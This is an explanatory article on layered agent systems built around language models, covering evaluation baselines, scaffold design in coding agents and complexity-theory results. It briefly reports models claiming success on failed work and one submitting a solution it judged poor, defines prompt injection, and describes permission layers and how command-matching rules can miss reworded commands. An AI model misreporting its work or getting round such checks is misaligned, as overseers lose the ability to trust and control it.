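# Agent systems built around a language model, and whether layering adds capabilities the model lacks

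## Models, scaffolds and what counts as a missing capability

An agent system is a computer program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps. The model produces text, and ordinary software around it supplies the input, acts on the output and repeats the exchange until the task ends. Developers have built such systems for research, software engineering, customer service and other work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of general-purpose AI, distinguishes models from systems, giving GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications.

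Agent systems often complete tasks that the model inside them fails when a user just asks it for the answer. Researchers disagree about whether the layers of software and additional model calls give the system a capability the model lacks, bring out one it already had, or merely spend more computation on the problem. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "the model cannot do it" has several meanings and different experiments test different ones.

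### From one call to an agent

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical parameters, or weights, stay fixed after training. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the response is complete. A call is one request and the text the model returns, which may include reasoning written before the answer. Longer reasoning uses more inference compute, the computation a system does while working on a task.

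Information from an earlier call reaches a later one only if software copies it into the new input. The context window, which is the most text a model can read and write in one call, limits how much can be copied. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a leading commercial model, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the response can fill at most 128,000. The AI company Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a window of this size holds more than 2,500 pages. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the text in the window grows, so the useful size is probably smaller.

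GPT-6 Astra accepts text and images but returns only text, so on its own it cannot open a file or buy a ticket. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that reports a successful booking at the end of its run, but the booking succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that connects the model's text to actions. It determines what the model receives, which tools it can use, what the system stores between calls and when the work stops.

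*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic cycle. The scaffold formats a prompt, passes the model's tool requests to the tools, appends the results to the conversation history and calls the model again, until a stopping condition is met. If a user wants a bug fixed, for example, the scaffold sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns text requesting a run of the test suite, and the scaffold runs the tests and adds the error message to the history. On the next call the model returns an edit, which the scaffold applies before running the tests again. A model in a loop like this is an agent. The standard simple version, ReAct, alternates written reasoning with actions.

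An agent needs such a loop, but it is less clear how much further engineering adds. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes a curve of success that starts at "no loop, no tool, no memory, no result". The curve rises steeply as developers add a few elements, such as a command line, a tool for reading and writing files, and a text file of background notes. It then flattens, and more work on the scaffold mainly improves safety and ease of use. The study did not test this hypothesis with a controlled comparison.

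A system is layered when the output of one model call becomes the instructions for another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares ReAct with two layered designs on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In one design, a call without tools writes a plan, which goes into a fresh prompt for execution. The other has three roles: a planner that splits up the task, an actor that carries out the parts with tools, and a rater that reviews progress and either ends the work or sends it back. The same model fills every role. In larger systems, an agent called an orchestrator hands out parts of a task to sub-agents, each of which receives one part and has its own context. Many also include a verifier, which judges outputs and can be a test suite, a proof checker or another model call.

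### Four baselines

When someone reports that a layered system succeeded where "the model alone" failed, the phrase can refer to at least four set-ups.

| Baseline | What the model gets | What a system shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| One-call | A single request and response | The whole package helps, for whatever reason |
| Plain-loop | The same tools in the simplest act-and-observe loop | The elaborate parts add something beyond access to tools |
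| Equal-compute | As many tokens as the elaborate system, in one long run or in repeated attempts | The organisation of the work matters, beyond its amount |
| Same-size training | New training, at the same size, to reproduce the system's results without the scaffold | The scaffold supplies something that this training did not put into the weights |

The one-call baseline is the easiest to beat. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) points out in *PACE* that a system of K agents working for T rounds makes roughly K × T calls where the baseline makes one, so the comparison mixes the effect of cooperation with the effect of extra attempts. Across nine published studies, *PACE* found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single call and the study also reported a baseline with several samples. In 53 of them, the gain vanished or turned negative against the sampled baseline.

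Debate between copies of a model is a good example. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answer questions from seven benchmarks. Each copy then received the others' answers and revised its own, and a majority vote settled the final answer. One copy alone averaged 62.0% accuracy, and the group reached 69.3% after two rounds of debate. But a vote on the five original answers, with no debate, reached 72.4%. The vote also took less computation, because debate starts by generating the same five answers. None of the nine versions of debate that Choi and colleagues tried on this model matched the vote on average.

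A line of arithmetic separates the two effects. Let O be the accuracy of one call, S the accuracy of the system and E the accuracy of the best uncoordinated use of the same compute. Then

S − O = (E − O) + (S − E).

The first bracket is the gain from extra computation, and the second is the gain from coordination. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this split to both models in the debate experiments, using the five-answer vote in place of E. Debate beat a single call by 4.5 percentage points on average, with voting adding 7.6 points and the debate that followed removing 3.1. Some other use of the same tokens might do better than a vote, so the contribution of debate in these tests could be even lower.

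Equal compute is hard to arrange. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a comparison might match: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, number of independent samples, and use of tools or verifiers. No experiment can hold all six equal between two different designs. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), for example, fixes the budget of reasoning tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes crediting a system with a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resources. If a baseline did as well as the system and used no more of those resources, the system gets no credit.

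Repeated attempts also require a way to choose among them. If each attempt independently succeeds 75% of the time, at least one of three will succeed about 98% of the time, but a user who can't tell which attempt is correct won't get a 98% success rate. Voting works for short answers that can match exactly. For a long proof or a program, the baseline needs a verifier, and a fair comparison gives the agent system the same one.

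The same-size training baseline changes the weights, so it tests whether a model of that size can learn a skill, not whether the original model already had it. *DCAS* (2026) reports a case in which training moved planning from a fixed scaffold into the model. This shows that a model of that size can learn to plan, which makes it hard to argue that only a scaffold could have supplied the skill. But every fine-tuned model in the study did worse on at least one scaffold outside its training, so some of what the models learned was specific to the scaffold they were trained with.

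### Three sources of gain

A scaffold can add computation by making more or longer calls to the model. It can also bring in outside information and tools, such as search results, a compiler's error messages or the contents of a database. Finally, it can add structure that people designed. For example, an engineer who makes the system write a failing test before it edits any code has put some professional knowledge into the software and deserves part of the credit for the result.

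*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two medical trials in which the benefit of GPT-4 depended mostly on how the work was structured. In a 2024 randomized trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the conventional group. A follow-up trial used the same model, cases and scoring, but had the clinician and the AI make separate assessments before the AI wrote a synthesis of both. Clinicians then scored 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. The new workflow also used some additional computation, because the synthesis required an extra call to the model.

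Most systems combine all three sources. Running a test suite, for example, uses tokens, returns information that was not in the weights, and happens at a point somebody planned. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes that developers report the model, the scaffold and the "world" of tools and accessible knowledge separately, along with the budget. Its audit of public reports that AI systems had solved open mathematical problems found that the reports left out information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its surroundings. A checker can still confirm the proofs, whatever produced them, but without that information readers can't tell how far the next model, or the same model in a simpler set-up, would get.

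### Whose capability is it?

Suppose a model makes mistakes when it multiplies two twelve-digit numbers in one call. Given a calculator tool, it returns the two numbers and a multiplication sign in the right format, software does the arithmetic, and the answer is correct every time. It is not obvious whether the model can now multiply.

One answer is that a model has a capability if it succeeds at the task when used suitably. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition of this type, in which a system has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Trying in this sense does not require intentions. A tester can treat an output as an attempt at multiplication if it changes when the numbers change but not when only the wording of the question changes. The paper also distinguishes competence (having a capability)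 from performance (displaying it successfully). A bad prompt or a missing tool can make a model perform badly at a task it is competent to do. On this view, a better scaffold often reveals a capability that an earlier test missed, and the difference between the two results is the elicitation gap.

It is hard to say which conditions are suitable. A scaffold that stored the answers to a test would make any model "capable" of passing it. The requirement that the model try helps a little. In the calculator case, the output matches whatever the calculator returns, even if the calculator is broken. This suggests that the model's own capability is operating a calculator, and that the multiplication happens elsewhere. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly distinguishes scaffolds that extend a capability from scaffolds that substitute for a missing one. If a model answers well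 with document search on and invents facts with it off, Reynolds argues, the score was "measuring the database, not the model". Removing the support is a clear test, but perhaps too strict. Many competent accountants would fail it if their paper were taken away, and Reynolds treats schooling and culture as background in the human case.

The other answer is that the capability belongs to the whole system. *Capabilities* (2024), a study of how to classify capabilities in general, allows a group of entities to have a capability, as an orchestra can play a symphony that none of its members could play alone. On this view, the model and the calculator together can multiply, and that settles the question. People who test agents tend to work this way. *Six misconceptions about large language models* recommends evaluating the deployed configuration and recording its prompts, tools and memory, and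 Anthropic describes testing an agent as testing "the harness and the model working together". A drawback is that each change of scaffold produces a new system to test. The question of whether layering adds capabilities also becomes almost trivial, because the answer is yes for any system that can do more than its parts.

Researchers cannot settle the question by dividing a score into the model's share and the scaffold's share, because the two interact. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a small test of 180 responses from three models. One scaffold raised a Claude model's score on one measure to the top of the scale but had no detectable effect on GPT-4o. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the model largely determines how an agent performs, but they compared only two scaffolds, both simple.

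For most purposes, stating what stays fixed is enough. "This model can operate a calculator" and "this system can multiply" are both true. A claim that layering added a capability becomes testable once it specifies a baseline, and comparison with a baseline given equal compute usually shows whether the layers themselves had any effect.

The choice matters in practice because safety decisions mostly apply to models, while people use systems. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra as its "first model to reach the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" under the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. Training-compute thresholds, which trigger legal duties once training a model uses more than a set amount of computation, do not reflect what people later build around the model or spend on running it. Similarly, when a company releases a model, its customers will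 write scaffolds that its testers never saw.

If a capability belongs to a model whenever suitable use can bring it out, safety testers have to look for the best set-up a skilled user would find, because a weak scaffold will make the measured risk too low. If capabilities belong to systems, approving a model leaves most questions about the products built on it unanswered. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that, for AI that finds and exploits software flaws, a single score for a model and scaffold together "does not measure the model", and that restrictions on models can therefore miss the systems that produce the results.

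## How a layered agent system is built

The scaffold around a model can be very small or very large. mini-SWE-agent, a research scaffold for fixing software bugs, has about 100 lines of code and one tool, while OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has grown to about 1.1 million lines. According to *Harness Engineering*, most of the code in such products has little to do with completing tasks. Coding agents are the best-documented kind of agent because researchers have been able to read their source code. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined thirteen open-source coding agents and found that eleven combined several kinds of loop, for example by putting a test-and-repair cycle inside a plain act-and-observe loop.

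### The plain loop

Without its error handling, mini-SWE-agent works roughly like this:

```
history = [system_prompt, task]
repeat:
    if steps, cost or time have reached their limit: stop
    reply = call_model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply contains the finish signal: stop
    result = run_command(reply)
    add result to history
```

Only one of these lines calls the model, and each call resends the whole history. The only tool is a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and it is enough because shell commands can search, read, edit and test code. Each command runs in a new shell, so a change of working directory doesn't carry over to the next command, and the prompt has to warn the model about this.

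In a single call, a model writes a whole bug fix without seeing whether any of it works. The loop removes that limit, but it also keeps all the model's mistakes in the history, where later calls may build on them. One study that Rombaut cites found that failing runs tend to repeat the same actions.

### What goes into the prompt

A model's weights contain nothing about the particular job or the tools available for it. The system prompt, a block of instructions at the start of every call, supplies this information along with rules of conduct. Six of the eleven agents in *Harness Engineering* have separately worded rules against doing more than the user asked, such as tidying nearby code during a bug fix. Rules in a prompt influence the model's output but don't guarantee compliance. In OpenCode, an open-source agent, the editing tool's description includes a warning that an edit will fail if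 the model has not read the file first, but no code in the tool checks this.

Tool definitions, which give each tool's name, purpose and request format, go into the same text. They take up room in every call, so Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads only a core subset of its 43 tools and provides a search tool for finding the others. The model may then never search for a tool it needs. In one common format for editing tools, the model quotes the text to change and supplies a replacement. The edit fails if the quotation contains an error or matches more than one place in the file. Rombaut suggests that developers settled on this format independently because models handle exact quotation more reliably than line numbers.

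A large codebase does not fit in the context window, so the system has to retrieve the relevant parts. Eight of Rombaut's thirteen agents leave this to the model, which requests keyword searches and opens files that look promising. Others build an index first. Aider, for example, maps which files refer to which and ranks them with PageRank, the algorithm Google devised to rank web pages by their links. Many document-search systems use embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together, but none of the eleven agents in *Harness Engineering* searches code this way. *Harness Engineering* attributes this to code changing too quickly for such an index to stay current, and to its exact names and file paths being well suited to keyword search. Keyword search still misses a function if its author used a different word from the one searched for. Locating the bug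 was the main bottleneck for the five agents traced in another study, which Rombaut cites.

### Plans, memory and compaction

Each call in the plain loop produces only the next action, and the work can drift from the goal over a long task. A plan written at the start, often as a to-do list, stays in the history as a reminder. But a plan can also keep the agent on a bad approach. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, recognised only at the fourth step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway.

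Agents usually store memory that outlasts the context window in text files. Many coding agents load a file such as AGENTS.md, in which people describe how a project works, and some agents also write their own notes. In an early Anthropic design for long projects, one agent turned a specification into a task list. A coding agent then built one feature at a time and left files from which the next session could continue. A false note can mislead every later session, and developers disagree about who should check for such errors. In Codex, a background agent extracts and merges notes from past sessions without asking anyone. Google's Gemini CLI also has an agent that extracts lessons from past sessions, but it puts them in an inbox for the user to review.

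Compaction replaces old history with a summary before the context window overflows. Claude Code does this when about 13,000 tokens of usable space remain. It strips out images, has the model summarise the conversation, and restores up to five files. Gemini CLI compacts at half the model's context limit and keeps the most recent 30% of the history word for word. A summary can drop a detail that later matters, such as a user's remark that a certain function must not change. Mistral Vibe therefore copies the user's earlier messages back into the context alongside the summary.

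A model's behaviour can also change as its context window fills up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit, so Anthropic made its scaffold restart with a fresh context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this reset as an example of a component that can become outdated as models improve.

### Sub-agents and verifiers

The orchestrator requests a sub-agent through a tool and supplies a brief. The scaffold runs a new loop with a separate history and, in most designs, returns only the final message, so the orchestrator gets the conclusion without the dozens of files the sub-agent may have read to reach it. This requires little tooling. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator had only a terminal, which it used to start sub-agents by launching new copies of itself. Recursive language models call themselves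 in this way to work through texts longer than their context windows.

A brief may omit something the orchestrator has already found, and the sub-agent's final message may omit something the orchestrator needs. In Codex, a sub-agent can inherit the full history or just the last few turns, though inheriting more history reduces the saving. Sub-agents working at the same time can also overwrite each other's edits. Anthropic has cautioned that coding offers fewer truly parallel tasks than research does, and *Harness Engineering* found that coding agents mostly use sub-agents to explore code and much less often to write it in parallel.

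Agent systems include verifiers because a model can report success when the work has failed. After each edit, Aider can run the project's tests and a linter, which is a program that looks for likely errors in code. It sends any error messages back to the model, up to three times by default. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, checks when the model gives a final answer. If the model has changed code but not tested the change, the scaffold rejects the answer and continues the loop. OpenHands, an open-source agent, offers a judge, which is a separate model call that reads the transcript of a finished run and either accepts the run or sends a further instruction.

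Tests miss errors that nobody thought to test for, and a model acting as judge may have the same blind spots as the model it judges. InfoQ (2026) reports that in an Anthropic design with separate planning, generating and evaluating agents, people still have to calibrate the evaluator's scoring at the start.

### Stopping rules and permissions

The loop usually ends when a reply contains no tool request. This depends on the model to stop requesting tools when the task is done, so many scaffolds also limit steps, spending or time, and some check for repetition. Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls, and after thirty turns it also uses model calls to check whether the agent is stuck. OpenCode pauses after three identical calls and lets the user decide whether to continue. A tight limit can cut off an agent that is only waiting for a slow job, but loosening it lets hopeless runs continue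 longer. In a third study that Rombaut cites, failed attempts used up to four times the resources of successful ones.

Permissions limit the damage from a bad command. The command may come from an ordinary mistake or from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. Codex has several layers of protection:

- Written rules allow some commands, forbid others and require approval for the rest.
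- A separate model call reviews actions that need approval. In the version Rombaut read, it scored each action's risk from 0 to 100 and blocked anything above 80.
- A sandbox, enforced by the operating system, restricts which files and network connections the commands can reach.

A rule that matches the text of a command can miss the same command written differently, and a model reviewing the command can misjudge it. A sandbox works however the command is worded, but it also blocks legitimate work that needs the network. Pi, a deliberately small agent, ships without a sandbox. According to its documentation, a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

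### One task through every layer

An orchestrator with sub-agents and a verifier can be a second short program that uses the plain loop as a building block:

```
plan = call_model("divide into parts", task, project_notes)
findings = []
repeat up to max_rounds times:
    for each part in plan:
        brief = call_model("write a brief", part, findings)
        report = run_plain_loop(brief)      # a sub-agent
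        add report to findings
    verdict = run_verifier(files)
    if verdict is "pass": stop
    plan = call_model("revise the plan", task, findings, verdict)
```

In this design, ordinary code fixes the order of events. In Claude Code and most other production agents, the order instead depends on what the model writes, because the orchestrator is itself a plain loop and starting a sub-agent is one of its tools.

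Suppose a user reports that an online shop sometimes applies a discount code twice. A run of such a system might go as follows.

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the system prompt, the tool definitions, the project's notes and the user's report.
2. The orchestrator's first reply is a plan: find where the shop applies discounts, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and run all the tests.
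3. A sub-agent with read-only tools gets the first part. It searches for "discount", opens nine files over fifteen calls, and returns three sentences. They explain that a certain function runs once when the customer enters the code and again when the page reloads.
4. A second sub-agent gets those three sentences and the next two parts of the plan. It writes a test, which fails as it should. Its first attempt at a fix goes wrong because the line it quotes occurs twice in the file. The tool returns an error, and the next call quotes more of the surrounding text.
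5. The sub-agent requests a command that would download a package. The rules require approval and the user refuses. The refusal enters the history like any other result, and the next call uses a library that is already installed.
6. The sub-agent reports that it has fixed the bug. The verifier runs the full test suite, and an older test fails, because customers paying with a gift card now get no discount at all. The first sub-agent had opened the gift-card file but left it out of its three sentences.
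7. The orchestrator puts the failed test into a new brief, another sub-agent corrects the fix, and every test passes. The orchestrator's next reply requests no tool, so the run ends.

A plain loop could have taken the same actions. It would also have had the gift-card file in its history while writing the first fix, so delegation partly caused the mistake in step 6. The verifier caught the mistake only because someone had written a test for gift cards. On the other hand, the plain loop would have included all nine files in every later call.

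### Three designs

mini-SWE-agent has a single history and no planner, sub-agents or compaction. Its developers kept it small on purpose, to separate what the model can do from what the scaffold adds. Any planning or checking happens only if the model writes it into its own replies.

Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the loop can start sub-agents whenever the model requests them. In a version of the source code from March 2026, the built-in types include one each for searching code, planning and running tests. The scaffold runs read-only tools in parallel and makes edits one at a time. Background sub-agents cannot show the user a permission request, so the scaffold denies any action that would need one. In an optional coordinator mode, a lead agent takes workers through research, synthesis, implementation and verification.

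Triframe, one of METR's two standard scaffolds (the other is ReAct), uses extra model calls to choose each action. Before every step, an adviser call suggests a strategy, several actor calls propose actions in parallel, and several rater calls compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. This guards against careless actions, since even one can set a run back badly. For example, METR saw Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code use up most of a limited number of queries with a script that didn't print the results. But the raters judge each action before its effect is known, and they can choose only from the actions the actors proposed.

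Some scaffolds also try the alternatives out. Moatless Tools, one of the agents in Rombaut's study, searches a tree of possible actions, scores the outcomes, and uses the scores to decide which branch to extend. It tracks file changes in memory, so it can return to an earlier branch directly. DARS-Agent also searches a tree, but to go back it has to reset its environment and replay every command from the start.

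### The cost in tokens

Because the loop sends the history again at every step, the amount a model reads grows with the square of the number of steps. Let P be the length of the initial prompt and d the number of tokens that each step adds. Step k reads P + (k − 1)d tokens, so n steps read

nP + d × n(n − 1)/2.

With an 829-token prompt and 500 new tokens per step, the model processes 82,900 + 2,475,000 input tokens over 100 steps, or about 2.56 million. Nearly all of these are repeats from earlier steps, since the history is only about 50,000 tokens long at the last step.

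| Arrangement | Tokens read in 100 steps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 2.56 million | Nothing, as long as the history fits in the window |
| Caching | 2.56 million, of which 0.05 million are new | Freedom to change earlier text |
| Compaction to a 1,000-token summary after every 20 steps | 0.68 million | Details of earlier steps |
| Five sub-agents with 20 steps each | 0.62 million | Each sub-agent's view of the others' work |

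Caching means that the provider stores its computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. The model still reads the full history, so no information is lost, but the context window fills up just as fast. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 100 steps cost as much as reading 0.30 million new tokens. If a word near the beginning changes, everything after it has to be processed again at the normal price. This is partly why Hermes includes the date in its prompt but not the time.

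Compaction and sub-agents save tokens by keeping each history short. The figure for compaction includes the four calls that write the summaries. The figure for sub-agents includes a 500-token brief for each one and six calls by the orchestrator, and it assumes the work divides cleanly. If each sub-agent needs ten more steps to explore code that another has already read, the total rises to 1.30 million tokens. Triframe uses more tokens because, with three actors and two raters, it makes six calls per action. If each call reads the whole history, 100 actions take about 15 million tokens.

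Measured runs show the same growth, though the size of a step varies greatly. Pan and colleagues ran one scaffold on a set of command-line tasks and recorded an average of 223 model calls and 10.4 million prompt tokens per task, while the model wrote only 17,500 tokens. With the figures above, the formula gives 12.6 million prompt tokens for 223 calls. When they gave Codex a plain-language version of the same scaffold's instructions, it averaged about 42 calls and 3.1 million prompt tokens per task, nearly seven times what the formula gives. Its prompts or its steps must have been much longer. Counting calls is therefore a poor way to match two systems' computation.

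### History

Most of these parts date from 2020 to 2024. Retrieval-augmented generation (2020) connected a language model to a document search, so that its answers could draw on text outside its weights. ReAct, now the standard loop, followed in 2022. In Reflexion (2023), an agent wrote a comment on each failed attempt and stored it for the next one. Rombaut traces this idea into today's test-and-repair loops. Tree of Thoughts (2023) had a model generate several partial solutions, evaluate them and search among them. Voyager (2023), an agent that played the video game Minecraft, saved working programs in a library and reused them in later tasks. SWE-agent (2024) gave the model special commands for viewing and editing code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) credits SWE-agent with the first experimental demonstration that a better interface can substantially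 improve results with the same model. The SWE-agent team later released mini-SWE-agent, which replaced the special commands with an ordinary shell.

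## Theory: what composed calls can compute that one call cannot

Even when an experiment shows that a scaffold raised a model's score, a better prompt or further training might have let the same model succeed in a single call. Complexity theory, the study of what resources a problem requires, can sometimes rule this out by proof. The proofs apply to idealised models, and some depend on conjectures.

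### Circuits, memory and time

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that turns a string of zeros and ones into an answer. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is how many steps must happen one after another. A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.

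| Class | What can solve the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates | Looking up one entry in a table |
| TC0 | The same circuits with threshold gates, which check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two numbers |
| NL | A machine that may guess, with room in memory for only a few positions in the input | Deciding whether a route exists in a network of one-way streets |
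| P | An ordinary computer in polynomial time | Finding the shortest route |
| PSPACE | An ordinary computer with polynomial memory and no time limit | Deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle of any size has a solution |
| EXPTIME | An ordinary computer in exponential time | Deciding who wins from a position in Go on a board of any size |

To decide whether a route leads from s to t, an NL machine stores its current junction and a count of its steps, and guesses which street to take next. The answer is yes if some sequence of guesses reaches t. With a million junctions, each stored number takes only about 20 bits.

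Each class includes everything in the classes above it in the table. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0, NL is smaller than PSPACE, and P is smaller than EXPTIME. They have not proved that NL contains anything outside TC0, although nearly all of them expect it does.

### One token, and many

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text in a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates every position in the text at the same time, by taking a weighted average of numbers from other positions and passing the result through a small network. A constant-depth circuit with threshold gates can do the sums, products and divisions this requires on numbers with about log n bits, where n is the length of the text. Because the number of layers is fixed, a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper. A transformer that produces a single token therefore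 computes a function in TC0. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) credits this result to Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2022) and Merrill and Sabharwal (2023).

A model can get past this limit by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Each token becomes input for the next, so intermediate results pass through the layers again, and the chain of dependent steps grows with the text. Several groups proved formal results about this in 2023 and 2024. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with polynomially many reasoning steps, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. They later proved that a number of steps proportional to log n adds much less and leaves the transformer inside TC0.

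Gai and colleagues also describe a result by Mirtaheri and others. Under a standard conjecture about circuits, one polynomially long chain of reasoning can solve a connectivity task that polynomially many short chains, combined by majority vote, cannot. When the steps of a task depend on one another, one long run may accomplish far more than many separate attempts that use the same total number of tokens. An equal-compute baseline that only takes votes would then be too weak.

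### A search program around an edge lookup

The theorem of Gai and colleagues concerns the task of deciding whether any route in a directed graph leads from a start s to a target t. A directed graph is a set of N points (vertices) joined by one-way links (edges). An N-by-N table records whether an edge leads from each vertex u to each vertex v.

In the scaffolded system, the model only answers questions of the form "is there an edge from u to v?" This lookup is in AC0 because a circuit can compare u with every row number and v with every column number at once, and output the one entry where both match.

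Ordinary software does the rest by breadth-first search. It keeps a list of visited vertices and a frontier of vertices reached in the last round. In each round it queries the model about every possible edge from the frontier to an unvisited vertex, and the new vertices it finds become the next frontier. It stops when a round finds no new vertices, and returns yes if t is on the visited list.

Take a graph with six vertices, s, a, b, c, d and t, and five edges: s→a, s→b, b→c, c→t and d→t.

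| Round | Frontier | Unvisited | Calls | Edges found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | a, b, c, d, t | 5 | s→a, s→b |
| 2 | a, b | c, d, t | 6 | b→c |
| 3 | c | d, t | 2 | c→t |
| 4 | t | d | 1 | none |

The search ends after 14 calls with the answer yes. Without the edge from c to t, it would have ended after 13 calls with the answer no. The edge from d to t would not have changed that, because no route leads to d. A vertex joins the frontier at most once, so the program never asks about the same pair twice and makes at most N² calls, or 36 here. The visited list, the frontier and the next frontier each take one bit per vertex, so with a few counters the program needs O(N) bits of memory, meaning at most a constant multiple of N.

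The other half of the theorem is that no student model can decide reachability correctly on every graph. A student must work from the whole table without the search program. It has a fixed number of layers, polynomial size, and at most c log₂(n + 1) reasoning tokens, where c is any constant. The proof has three steps.

1. **Short reasoning collapses into a circuit.** There are only polynomially many texts of logarithmic length. With two possible symbols and an input of 36 bits, six reasoning steps allow just 64 texts. A circuit can contain a separate checker for each possible text, run them all in parallel, and accept if one of them passes. This adds only two levels of depth, so the student's whole computation stays in TC0. The argument fails for long reasoning, because 36 binary steps would already allow about 69 billion texts.
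2. **Every problem in NL is a reachability problem in disguise.** Treat each possible state of the guessing machine as a vertex, and each legal step as an edge. The machine can accept exactly when a route leads from its starting state to an accepting one. An AC0 circuit can do this translation, so the translation contributes nothing outside TC0.
3. **The two circuits combine.** If a student could decide reachability, its circuit with the translation in front would solve any problem in NL at constant depth. All of NL would then lie within TC0, contrary to the assumption.

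The conclusion holds for every setting of the weights, so no training method could overcome it. This makes the theorem relevant to the same-size training baseline. It does not fully explain the distillation experiments that Gai and colleagues also ran, in which somewhat larger students caught up with the scaffolded system, because the theorem rules out even a polynomially larger student.

### Whether the assumption still holds

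The assumption that NL is not contained in TC0 still appears to be open, though AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory during 2026. Gai and colleagues called it a conjecture in October. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described proving strong limits on general TC0 circuits as a central open problem, and noted that no such limits are known even for threshold circuits of depth three. Gai and colleagues need the assumption only for circuits that a simple procedure can generate, but nobody seems to have proved that either.

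The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) of 7 October lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. One shows that random choices give a machine with logarithmic memory no extra power. That result is related but does not settle how NL compares with TC0, and none of the titles in the collection mentions an answer to that question. A proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, followed in November. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

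Wide belief is weaker evidence than it used to be. Since 1999, researchers had derived many results from the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm that beats the supposed limit. A similar surprise about reachability would remove the theorem's second half. Another polynomial-time program could then replace breadth-first search, but only if P contains something outside TC0, which is also unproved.

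Some separations do not depend on a conjecture. The circuits in the theorem lie within NL, which is provably smaller than PSPACE. A program with polynomial memory and no time limit can solve everything in PSPACE, even if each call to the model does only a trivial lookup. Composed calls can therefore certainly solve some problems that a single call with very short reasoning cannot, though the system may need exponentially many calls. Unconditional limits can also be proved by assuming that the model calculates with less precise numbers. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) does this for models whose numbers have a fixed number of bits, even when they can write a logarithmic amount of reasoning.

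### Longer reasoning and the context window

On the six-vertex graph, a model could write out the 14 checks and answer in one call. In general, the search takes polynomially many steps, so a transformer that can write enough reasoning tokens can do all of it in one call. For a graph with 1,000 vertices, log₂ n is about 20, so the theorem covers students that write some small multiple of 20 tokens, while GPT-6 Astra can write 128,000. The theorem therefore separates the scaffold from a model that answers almost immediately, which is a much weaker baseline than one call to a current reasoning model.

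Writing out a million edge checks would still exceed GPT-6 Astra's maximum response, although a search that listed only existing edges could be much shorter. Once the work no longer fits in one call, it is more useful to compare ways of managing a bounded context.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) makes this comparison. Its recursive model uses two commands, "call" and "return", to hand subtasks to copies of itself. This is similar to an orchestrator using sub-agents, except that every sub-agent can start further sub-agents. The software stores the text of paused copies outside the context window. The following results are for a context of polynomial length.

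| Arrangement | What it can solve |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generation in one growing text | P |
| Summarisation, or recursion to a fixed depth | PSPACE |
| Recursion to any depth | At least EXPTIME |

Ordinary generation has to stop when the context is full. If the context holds S tokens, the model writes at most S tokens, and each takes work roughly proportional to S, so the total is about S² ordinary computing steps. If S is polynomial in the length of the input, so is the total.

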